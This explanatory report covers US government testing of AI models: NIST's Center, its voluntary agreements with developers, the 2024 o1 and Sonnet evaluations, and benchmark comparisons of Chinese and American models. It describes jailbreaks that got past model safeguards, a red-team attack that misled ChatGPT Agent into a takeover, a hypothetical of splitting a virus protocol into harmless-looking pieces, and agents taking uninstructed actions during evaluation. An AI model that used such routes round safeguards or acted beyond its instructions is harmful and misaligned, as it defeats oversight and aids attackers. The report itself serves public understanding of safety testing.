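# Government AI red-teaming and capability benchmarking with private partners

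## What government AI testing is and who runs it in the United States

Government AI testing is how public agencies find out what artificial intelligence models can do, especially what harm they could help someone do, and how easily people can make them misbehave. In the United States, the main civilian office for this work is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency in the Commerce Department. The office has had three names since 2023 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In this report, "the Center" refers to the office under all three names.

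The Center tests models built by others and works with developers through voluntary agreements. Companies supply the models, usually much of the computing power, and sometimes the test questions. Officials and the companies currently decide mostly case by case which models to test, what to test them for, who will help, and how much of the results to publish. People disagree about whether Congress should settle more of these questions by law.

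### The kinds of test

Suppose a developer is about to release a language model called Heron, and officials want to know whether it would help a person with little training grow a dangerous virus or break into a hospital's network. Testing a model before its release is called pre-deployment testing, and it can take several forms.

The cheapest kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators give to different models to compare their scores. Suppose Heron correctly answers 140 of 200 questions about virology laboratory problems, or 70%, and the developer's previous model scored 50%. The officials have learned in an afternoon that Heron is much stronger on this material than its predecessor. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, recommended benchmarks particularly to organizations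 short of time, expertise or resources, but said that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives."

Even the 70% score has some uncertainty, and how much depends on what the officials want to measure. According to the trade outlet Executive Gov, NIST separates benchmark accuracy, the score on the test questions themselves, from generalized accuracy, an estimate for the wider population of similar questions. If the officials care only about these 200 questions, the answer is 70%, give or take some variation between runs. If the 200 questions represent all the problems a virologist might meet, there is also sampling error. For n questions drawn at random and a true success rate p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs from roughly 64% to 76%, so a rival model that scores 67% may be no worse than Heron.

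NIST also promotes the generalized linear mixed model. In the simplest version, an analyst sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a population. An analyst who specifies the statistical model correctly can state the uncertainty more precisely and learn something about the benchmark's makeup.

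If Heron's training data contained a benchmark's questions and answers, part of its score comes from memory, and no statistical method can correct for that. One remedy is to keep the questions private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described a NIST program that grades models on exclusive data. A score can also understate what Heron knows, because Heron may refuse to answer due to its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help. Officials who test only the public version then measure the refusals and learn little about the knowledge behind them.

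A capability evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, and a benchmark is one kind. Another kind gives the model a task. For example, the officials connect Heron to a computer with hacking tools and tell it to steal a password file from a simulated hospital network. This shows whether Heron can carry out a thirty-step attack and recover when a step fails, which a list of questions can't test. Success proves that Heron has the ability, but the simulated network may lack the defenders that a real hospital might have. Failure is only weak evidence of the limit of Heron's abilities, because the evaluators may have given it poor tools or too few attempts.

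These tests are risky because a capable agent (a model that can act through software tools) may do things nobody asked for. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint document from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" during training or evaluation. The practices begin with technical controls and include notifying the government.

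Red-teaming is structured adversarial testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the color to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to test the security of classified systems.

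A red team given two weeks with Heron might discover that it refuses to write out a virus protocol but will supply it in forty harmless-looking pieces. The developer can then close that route, but officials still don't know how often Heron fails or how many other routes remain. If the team finds nothing, officials learn only that those testers didn't find a problem in two weeks.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red-teaming looks for flaws in the model and neglects the surrounding system, which includes the users, the connected software, and the organization that chose to deploy it. They want red teams to start before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. This is a fair criticism of a company testing a product. It applies less to an agency that wants to know whether a model could help with a weapon, since many products may use the same model. It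 still applies in part, because filters and account monitoring also belong to the system, and a team that sees only the bare model will misjudge what a real attacker would face.

To measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it, the officials need an uplift study, because none of these tests measures the effect on people. They might recruit 100 volunteers with no laboratory training, randomly assign half to use Heron along with the internet and half to use the internet alone, and give everyone the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. If 30 of the 50 with Heron succeed and 20 of the 50 without it do, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is nearly 10 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 point to about 39, and Heron might make almost no difference or a very large one. Halving the width of that interval would take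 about 400 volunteers. The stand-in may also be easier or harder than the real procedure in ways that only a weapons specialist could judge.

Measuring uplift is the method that comes closest to answering officials' question, but the guidance on it is still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft guide for comment on November 24, ten months after the draft on benchmarks, and the comment period runs until February 22, 2027. NIST also uses the word for beneficial effects, as in "workforce or productivity uplift."

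A testbed is a facility or computing environment, physical or virtual, equipped for rigorous and repeatable tests. For Heron, it might be a copy of a water utility's control room, with real pumps and the utility's own software, where evaluators can run the same attack fifty times and reset everything between runs. They would learn how the model behaves around equipment that no one would let it touch in a working utility, but not how it would handle anything the builders left out of the copy. Testbeds can also be simpler. For example, NIST's free program Dioptra lets developers and users measure how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance.

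### What each side brings

The developer has Heron, including any version without safeguards, and the staff who know how to get the best performance from it. The developer also has the computing power to run agent tests, which can take hours and which evaluators need to repeat many times.

The government has knowledge that no company can lawfully collect. Weapons scientists know which steps in making a pathogen or a chemical agent most people fail at, and intelligence officers know how foreign hackers work. Without their help, a test-writer may write 200 questions about the easy steps. Much of this knowledge is classified, so the government cannot put it in a public benchmark and often cannot share it with the developer. The Center leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on classified ones.

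Each side in a joint test therefore has information it wants to keep from the other. One response is the Center's agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data its users cannot see. NIST wants evaluations that meet the security requirements of both AI developers and data owners.

Another advantage of government testing is that the government has no product to sell, while a developer that grades its own model has a financial stake in the result. This advantage has limits. The Center's tasks include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and securing American dominance of international standards, so it is more credible as a neutral judge between two American developers than between an American and a Chinese one. American developers also cooperate voluntarily (OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements,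 in 2024), which gives the Center some reason to judge a current model leniently in order to keep access to the next one.

### One office, three names

The Center grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order told NIST to create benchmarks for harmful capabilities, write guidelines for red-teaming, and arrange testing environments with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, according to NIST's *Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks*. The government announced the US AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, arrived in February 2024, and its initial budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

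On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Carvao, 2025). The new name replaced "safety" with "innovation," and the office stayed inside NIST with a new mission. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators, then promised that their systems would "remain secure to our national security standards." In an opinion piece, Carvao called the language somewhat contradictory, which seems right. In practice, the new mission narrowed the testing to what the department called demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and added a strong interest in foreign models.

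The third name follows from a change of vocabulary across the whole government. On September 29, 2026 President Trump signed the order published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Its purpose, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), was to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence." Federal documents now say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to say "AI." In ordinary technical usage superintelligence means a system far beyond human ability, but the federal term covers the commercial models that agencies were already testing. The order leaves existing legal definitions of AI unchanged for now, as Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*

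CAISI became CAISSI within two weeks of that order, between September 29 and October 12, 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on October 12, and the Center signed the joint guidance on incidents under that name later that month.

The work itself hardly moved. On its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST lists six tasks:

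- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of SI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition;
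- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways in);
- coordinate with other agencies on methods and on evaluations;
- represent American interests abroad on regulation and standards.

These six tasks are almost word for word the same as those of June 2025. The main differences are that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which the older list named as a partner.

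### Which director

Orders and bills on AI testing often refer to "the Director," which can mean any of four officials. The Director of NIST runs the whole measurement agency, and the director of the Center runs one office inside it. The Director of the National Security Agency heads the electronic intelligence service and has a role in the classified cyber testing that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The Director of the National Science Foundation heads an agency that funds university research and is involved in AI testing mostly through testbeds. When a provision lets "the Director" choose which models to test, its effect depends on which official it means.

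For part of 2026, one man held two of the four posts. Chris Fall resigned as head of the Center in July after three months, and the Director of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the Center six months earlier. Three senior officials of the Center were reportedly to move to the White House and report to them. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If the report is accurate, a law that gave a power to the Center's director in 2026 might have given it to someone who was not making the decisions.

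### "Shall" and "may"

Discretion, in law, is a decision that a statute or order leaves to an official's judgment. Drafters usually signal it with a single verb.

Section 2(a) of Executive Order 14409, dated June 2, 2026, required the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive networks, to act within 30 days, by July 2 (Federal Register, 2026). It provides that the committee "shall prioritize the cyber defense" of those networks. This was mandatory, but the committee's members could decide how much money or effort counted as prioritizing.

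Under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the Director of NIST "may" support measurement research and the development of best practices for trustworthy AI. One Director could lawfully build a large program under that clause, and the next could lawfully close it. Congress can object at a hearing or attach conditions to the budget, but nobody can sue to require the program.

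A "shall" in an executive order binds officials because they answer to the president, and it lasts until a president withdraws the order, as President Trump did in January 2025 with the 2023 order. A "shall" in a statute lasts until Congress changes it. Drafters can also write a "shall" that leaves officials much of the discretion of a "may." If Congress wrote that the Director shall test frontier models "as the Director determines appropriate," a Director who tested one model a year could claim to have met the duty.

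## Voluntary testing agreements between the US government and AI developers

The Center tests unreleased American models because their developers have agreed to let it; no federal statute requires AI companies to provide them. It announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do. These memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted at the time in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so the government could not have sued to obtain OpenAI's next model if the company had withheld it.

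### What the companies agreed to

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the 2024 memoranda covered access to each company's major new models before and after public release, joint research on how to measure and reduce risks, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements. The Center planned to prepare that feedback with the British government's testing body, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), since renamed the UK AI Security Institute.

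Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in 2026. NIST announced them on May 5 and said it had renegotiated the older ones to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing" under updated memoranda, bringing the total to five companies.

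NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the government's fullest public description of the current terms:

- The Center can evaluate models before release and go on assessing them afterward.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Evaluators from across the government can take part, and testing can happen in classified environments.
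- Evaluators regularly give feedback through an interagency taskforce that the Center convenes.

The reduced safeguards keep refusals from lowering the scores. In July 2026, for example, the Center and UK AISI compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American models whose parameters are private. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they ran the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. In classified settings, weapons scientists can also ask a model questions that they could not send to a company's ordinary servers.

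Microsoft also described its agreement in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The company promised to work with NIST on better methods of adversarial testing, including shared datasets and workflows, and compared the work to checking a car's airbags and brakes. A parallel British agreement covers high-risk capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations.

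These descriptions omit the terms that would matter in a dispute. The administration did not disclose the agreements' details or any controls it might impose after a bad result, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Outsiders can't tell how many days of access the Center gets before a launch, what counts as a major new model, who pays for the computing, or whether a company can block publication. It is also unclear whether the agreements require developers to supply models without safeguards. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists this among the things the companies agreed to, while NIST wrote only that developers often do it.

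The announcement was gone from the government's website within a week. Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that on May 11 the Commerce Department's link led to an error page, and later to the Center's general website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, officials told the Center's staff to take the page down but didn't say why.

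Deleting the announcement did not in itself cancel the agreements, and testing seems to have continued. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cites two people familiar with the Center's role who said it had. But the text of the agreements isn't public, so the announcement was outsiders' main source of information about them.

### One evaluation, from access to report

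The best public record of a test under these agreements dates from late 2024, when the Center and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The scores are now out of date. By July 2026, the strongest American models were completing an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The procedure is still worth examining because NIST lists no comparable report on an American model since the 2024 tests.

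US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as they were then called, described the o1 test in detail. OpenAI gave them an early version of o1 for a limited period before the model's release on December 5. The early version lacked some of the protections planned for the public one and had trouble formatting its commands to software tools.

The evaluators began with a small practice set of tasks and read the transcripts for failures caused by their own setup. They rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from formatting errors. When they ran the full set, some bugs remained, so they went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. Without these fixes, a model that fails because of a misplaced quotation mark will look less dangerous than it is.

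In many of the tests, o1 worked as an agent. The evaluators' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools, and a record of everything it had done so far, and o1 replied with a proposed action. The software ran the action on an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record, and sent the record back to o1. This cycle repeated until o1 succeeded or ran out of steps.

The Center tested hacking ability with Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional competitions. Each challenge requires finding a hidden string of characters, called a flag, so a computer can score the result. Every model got ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The Center's main measure, Pass@10, counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. o1 solved 18 of the 40 (45%), and the best of the older models solved 14 (35%). Their average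 success rates on single attempts were 34.5% and 29.8%. Pass@10 is more relevant to attackers who can check the result and try again, while the single-attempt rate is more relevant to those who would be detected after one failure.

The standard error on o1's 45% was 8 percentage points, so a 10-point lead could easily be luck. The results on individual challenges are somewhat better evidence of a real advance. o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. The human baseline was the time the first team took to solve each challenge in the original competition. These times ranged from two minutes to nearly 25 hours. No model solved any challenge that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes.

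UK AISI used 47 challenges it chose itself. Experts had written 32 of them privately, partly to keep the answers out of training data, and reviewers had rated the difficulty of each. On tasks for a "technical non-expert," o1 scored 79% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90%. On tasks for an apprentice with one to three years' experience, o1 scored 36% and Sonnet 46%. (The summary of the cyber results also lists 46% for o1, but the detailed results and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both list 36%.) There were only 13 apprentice tasks, so the ten-point gap amounts to little more than one task. Two tasks were at expert level and none were at the level of a national intelligence service, so even a perfect score would have given officials almost no evidence about whether o1 could help such a service.

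After automatic scoring, specialists from the NSA and CISA read the transcripts of the American tests and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the models might be able to do in real operations.

The biology results depended heavily on how the Center tested o1. It used part of LAB-Bench, a public benchmark on practical laboratory work that includes scores from PhD-level experts. Without outside tools, o1 did worse than the experts in every category except reading tables. With software for handling DNA and protein sequences, it came close to them on sequence questions. On 33 questions about cloning procedures, it matched them when evaluators took its most common answer from 20 attempts. Scores generally fell when the Center turned some multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, but many of the answers marked wrong were off by one, such as 380 where the key had 379.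 UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings.

The last area was software and AI development. The Center gave o1 nine tasks that involved improving a machine learning model, scored on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% matched the best human result. o1 averaged 48% and the best comparison model 49%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the comparison models, therefore scored at most 49%. A month earlier, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* had reported a score of 57% for the same model on what seems to be the same benchmark. A change in the agent software or the scoring probably explains the difference, and the institutes warned that their error bars leave out the effect of agent design. Comparing scores across these reports is therefore risky, although comparing two models within one report is reasonable.

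Only the Sonnet test covered safeguards. The Center tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most worked. UK AISI also tried private jailbreaks and found that it could routinely get past the safeguards.

The institutes shared their initial findings with each developer before the model's release. NIST published the Sonnet results on November 19, four weeks after that model came out, and the o1 results on December 18, 13 days after o1 came out. Anthropic had already mentioned the joint testing in an October addendum to its model documentation.

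In their Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release," and they repeated the warning for o1. The companies still decided whether to release their models. The institutes had spent much less on each task than a human worker would have cost, and they expected users to find better techniques than they had found in the time available, so the scores are best read as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

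### Finding and fixing flaws in 2025

In 2025 the work shifted from one-off pre-launch tests to longer searches for security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of this work on September 12.

The clearest case is the testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. The Center had early access and later red-teamed the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. The team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way, but when it combined them with a technique for misleading the model, the full attack worked about half the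 time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

UK AISI spent the summer testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened the system in response, UK AISI tested it again, and the two met roughly every week. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by fixing the product, changing how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of the programs that detect harmful requests. By the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings during development, so OpenAI would probably have banned the account before the attack was ready.

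*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both governments also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen conversations with Claude for attempts to get harmful help. Testers found ways around early versions, and Anthropic patched them. In one case, Anthropic decided that a patch would leave the underlying weakness in place, so it restructured the safeguards.

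The testers had far more access and information than a real attacker would. Anthropic supplied models at every level of protection, including none, along with internal documents on known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers. OpenAI turned off account bans and let UK AISI read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. Such access makes the search for vulnerabilities much quicker, but OpenAI pointed out that some of the flaws would have been very hard for an outsider to find. A count of vulnerabilities therefore exaggerates the danger from ordinary criminals.

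All these details come from the companies. Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both referred readers to the companies' blog posts. UK AISI also confirmed that it had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The public has therefore learned about flaws that the companies fixed, but not about any they chose not to fix.

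### The taskforce and the forty evaluations

The Center is small and relies on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs, for specialist knowledge. The government set up the taskforce in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024); the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than 10 agencies were taking part.

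Members lend experts and equipment, help design new evaluations, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Their work covers nuclear and biological weapons, critical infrastructure, and conventional military uses, among other subjects. The o1 test is a rough example of how they divide the work. The Center ran the evaluation, NSA and CISA specialists helped with the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with biology.

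By May 5, 2026, the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers were therefore often sharing models before launch. The total is a poor measure of the work's depth, since one evaluation might be a quick run of benchmarks and another might take months. NIST didn't break the total down by company or subject.

Very few of the results from testing under the agreements are public. Apart from the two joint reports of 2024, the model evaluations that NIST lists all focus on Chinese models, which the Center can download or rent without anyone's permission, and include American models only for comparison.

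### What voluntary access can and can't do

Supporters of the voluntary system can point to its speed. The Center and OpenAI found and fixed a serious vulnerability in ChatGPT Agent without a regulation, hearing or legal demand. NIST drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology, and Anthropic communicated daily with government testers at critical moments. If an agency had to write a formal rule before each new kind of test, it would usually be testing outdated products.

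Trust and candor are harder to measure but probably matter more. A company can comply with a law requiring it to provide a model by handing over a login and a page of instructions. It is much harder to write a law that makes engineers explain where they think their safeguards are weak. Anthropic gave testers its list of documented vulnerabilities, which let them concentrate on promising targets. If regulators could use that list to justify a fine, the company's lawyers would want to review it first, and engineers might stop writing it.

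The objection to voluntary agreements is that a developer can withhold a model or ignore a finding. Transformer points out that nobody at the leading AI companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the Center. The Sonnet test is a mild example, in which both institutes got past the version of the safeguards they tested and Anthropic released the model. That choice was defensible in 2024, when the model was well below human experts on most of the biology questions and jailbreaks also worked on other companies' models, but only Anthropic had the power to make it. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has withheld a model, because neither the full terms nor a list of the models tested is public.

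Most findings on record so far are ones a developer would want to act on anyway. A flaw that lets criminals impersonate ChatGPT users, for example, is bad for OpenAI's business, and the company would have fixed it no matter who reported it. A developer would have more reason to resist a finding that its model gives real help with a biological weapon, if that finding came a week before a launch on which it had spent billions. There is no public example of the Center reporting such a finding, so outsiders cannot say whether the voluntary system would work in that case.

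Compelling developers to hand over models would also leave officials free to disregard the Center's test results. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities. The Center seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, the tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

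The same episode weakens the argument from trust. The Center belongs to the department that blocked the models, so a developer that gives it a version without safeguards is also giving evidence to a department that can take the product off the market. That could discourage candor. Anthropic had another reason for caution, because in April 2026 the White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into his job as head of the Center. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward the company.

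Like the Center, UK AISI has no power to compel developers, but it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the Center with none. The Center may have found things that the companies left out or that are classified, so the count is not a fair measure of what each found. Still, it suggests that finding flaws depends more on money and people than on legal force, which matters more once a flaw has been found.

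Although OpenAI benefits from the present system, it has argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger Center. It has a commercial interest in this, since it also hopes that a single national regime will replace differing state laws.

### Who may publish

The undisclosed terms include whether a developer can stop the Center from publishing. The known restriction on publishing came from the government. On June 26, 2026, US Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had ordered the Center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026).

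On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had provided the final model, a version without guardrails, and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and reported that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required "review and approval" of the post (METR, 2026). Seven months earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had listed transparency as one of the reasons for inviting outside assessors, but requiring the company's approval limits how much transparency they can provide.

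METR's work with Anthropic that spring was more open. Anthropic had published a report arguing that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed. The reviewers had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report and had asked the company more than two dozen questions. In the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, they tried to mark where their conclusions relied on evidence that readers could not see.

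In autumn 2026 both companies went further and gave private evaluators internal access. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. For METR, these terms are a clear improvement on the approval that OpenAI required in June.

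These arrangements are voluntary too, and the companies chose the evaluators. But Anthropic has publicly promised not to veto METR's reports, and neither a developer nor the government has publicly promised the Center anything similar. The embedded evaluators are now more likely than the Center to give the public answers to most questions about what happens inside American AI companies. Weapons are the main exception, because private evaluators generally lack the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's advice would work. The best evidence on that is probably in the Center's unpublished results.

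## US government benchmark comparisons of Chinese and American models

The Center keeps most of its results on American models private, but since September 2025 it has published reports comparing Chinese models with American ones. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the Center to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The reported June 2026 order to stop publishing does not seem to have covered these reports, since the Center released two more assessments in July and another after mid-August.

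The Chinese models in the series are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run or modify them. The Center therefore can't lose access to them by publishing a bad score. American businesses already use such models widely because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated the subject with the House's select committee on China.

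### The published reports

The first report came out on September 30, 2025, and covered DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the Center tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models tested, trailed the best American model on almost every benchmark.

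The gap varied widely by subject. CAISI (2025) repeated many of the scores that December in an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. On Cybench, the hacking challenges that the Center had also given o1, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in public software projects, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 54.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the best American model led by about one percentage point.

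In April 2026 the Center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro against GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks in five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics). It found V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated (CAISI, 2026). V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, so the Center put it eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had placed it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

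Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on June 16. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the model mainly with GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The table shows some of the scores in percent, each followed by one standard error.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
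| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | not tested | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
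| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 97.7 ± 1.0 |

The Center concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, overall and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in hacking. Judging by release dates, it was about six months behind the American models overall and four months behind in hacking.

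GLM-5.3 followed on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. NIST published an assessment of this model too. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST identified it as the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

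The House committee also cites an unnamed American developer, which reported in September that the new model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee concluded that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity. That is a fair reading of the hacking results, since GLM-5.2 was already only about four months behind on that measure. However, the comparison with Mythos Preview comes from a company that competes with Z.ai.

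### Public tests, private tests and settings

Developers could not simply download two of the nine benchmarks used to test V4 Pro. One was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that its makers call "semi-private" because a few outsiders may have seen it. V4 Pro scored 46% on it, against 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. The other was PortBench, which the Center built.

In a PortBench task, a model must rewrite a working command-line program from one programming language into another, such as from Python into Rust. The Center runs the new version against hidden test cases and records the highest percentage it passes. Because the tasks are private, a model can't have memorized the answers, as it might have with the public SWE-bench Verified.

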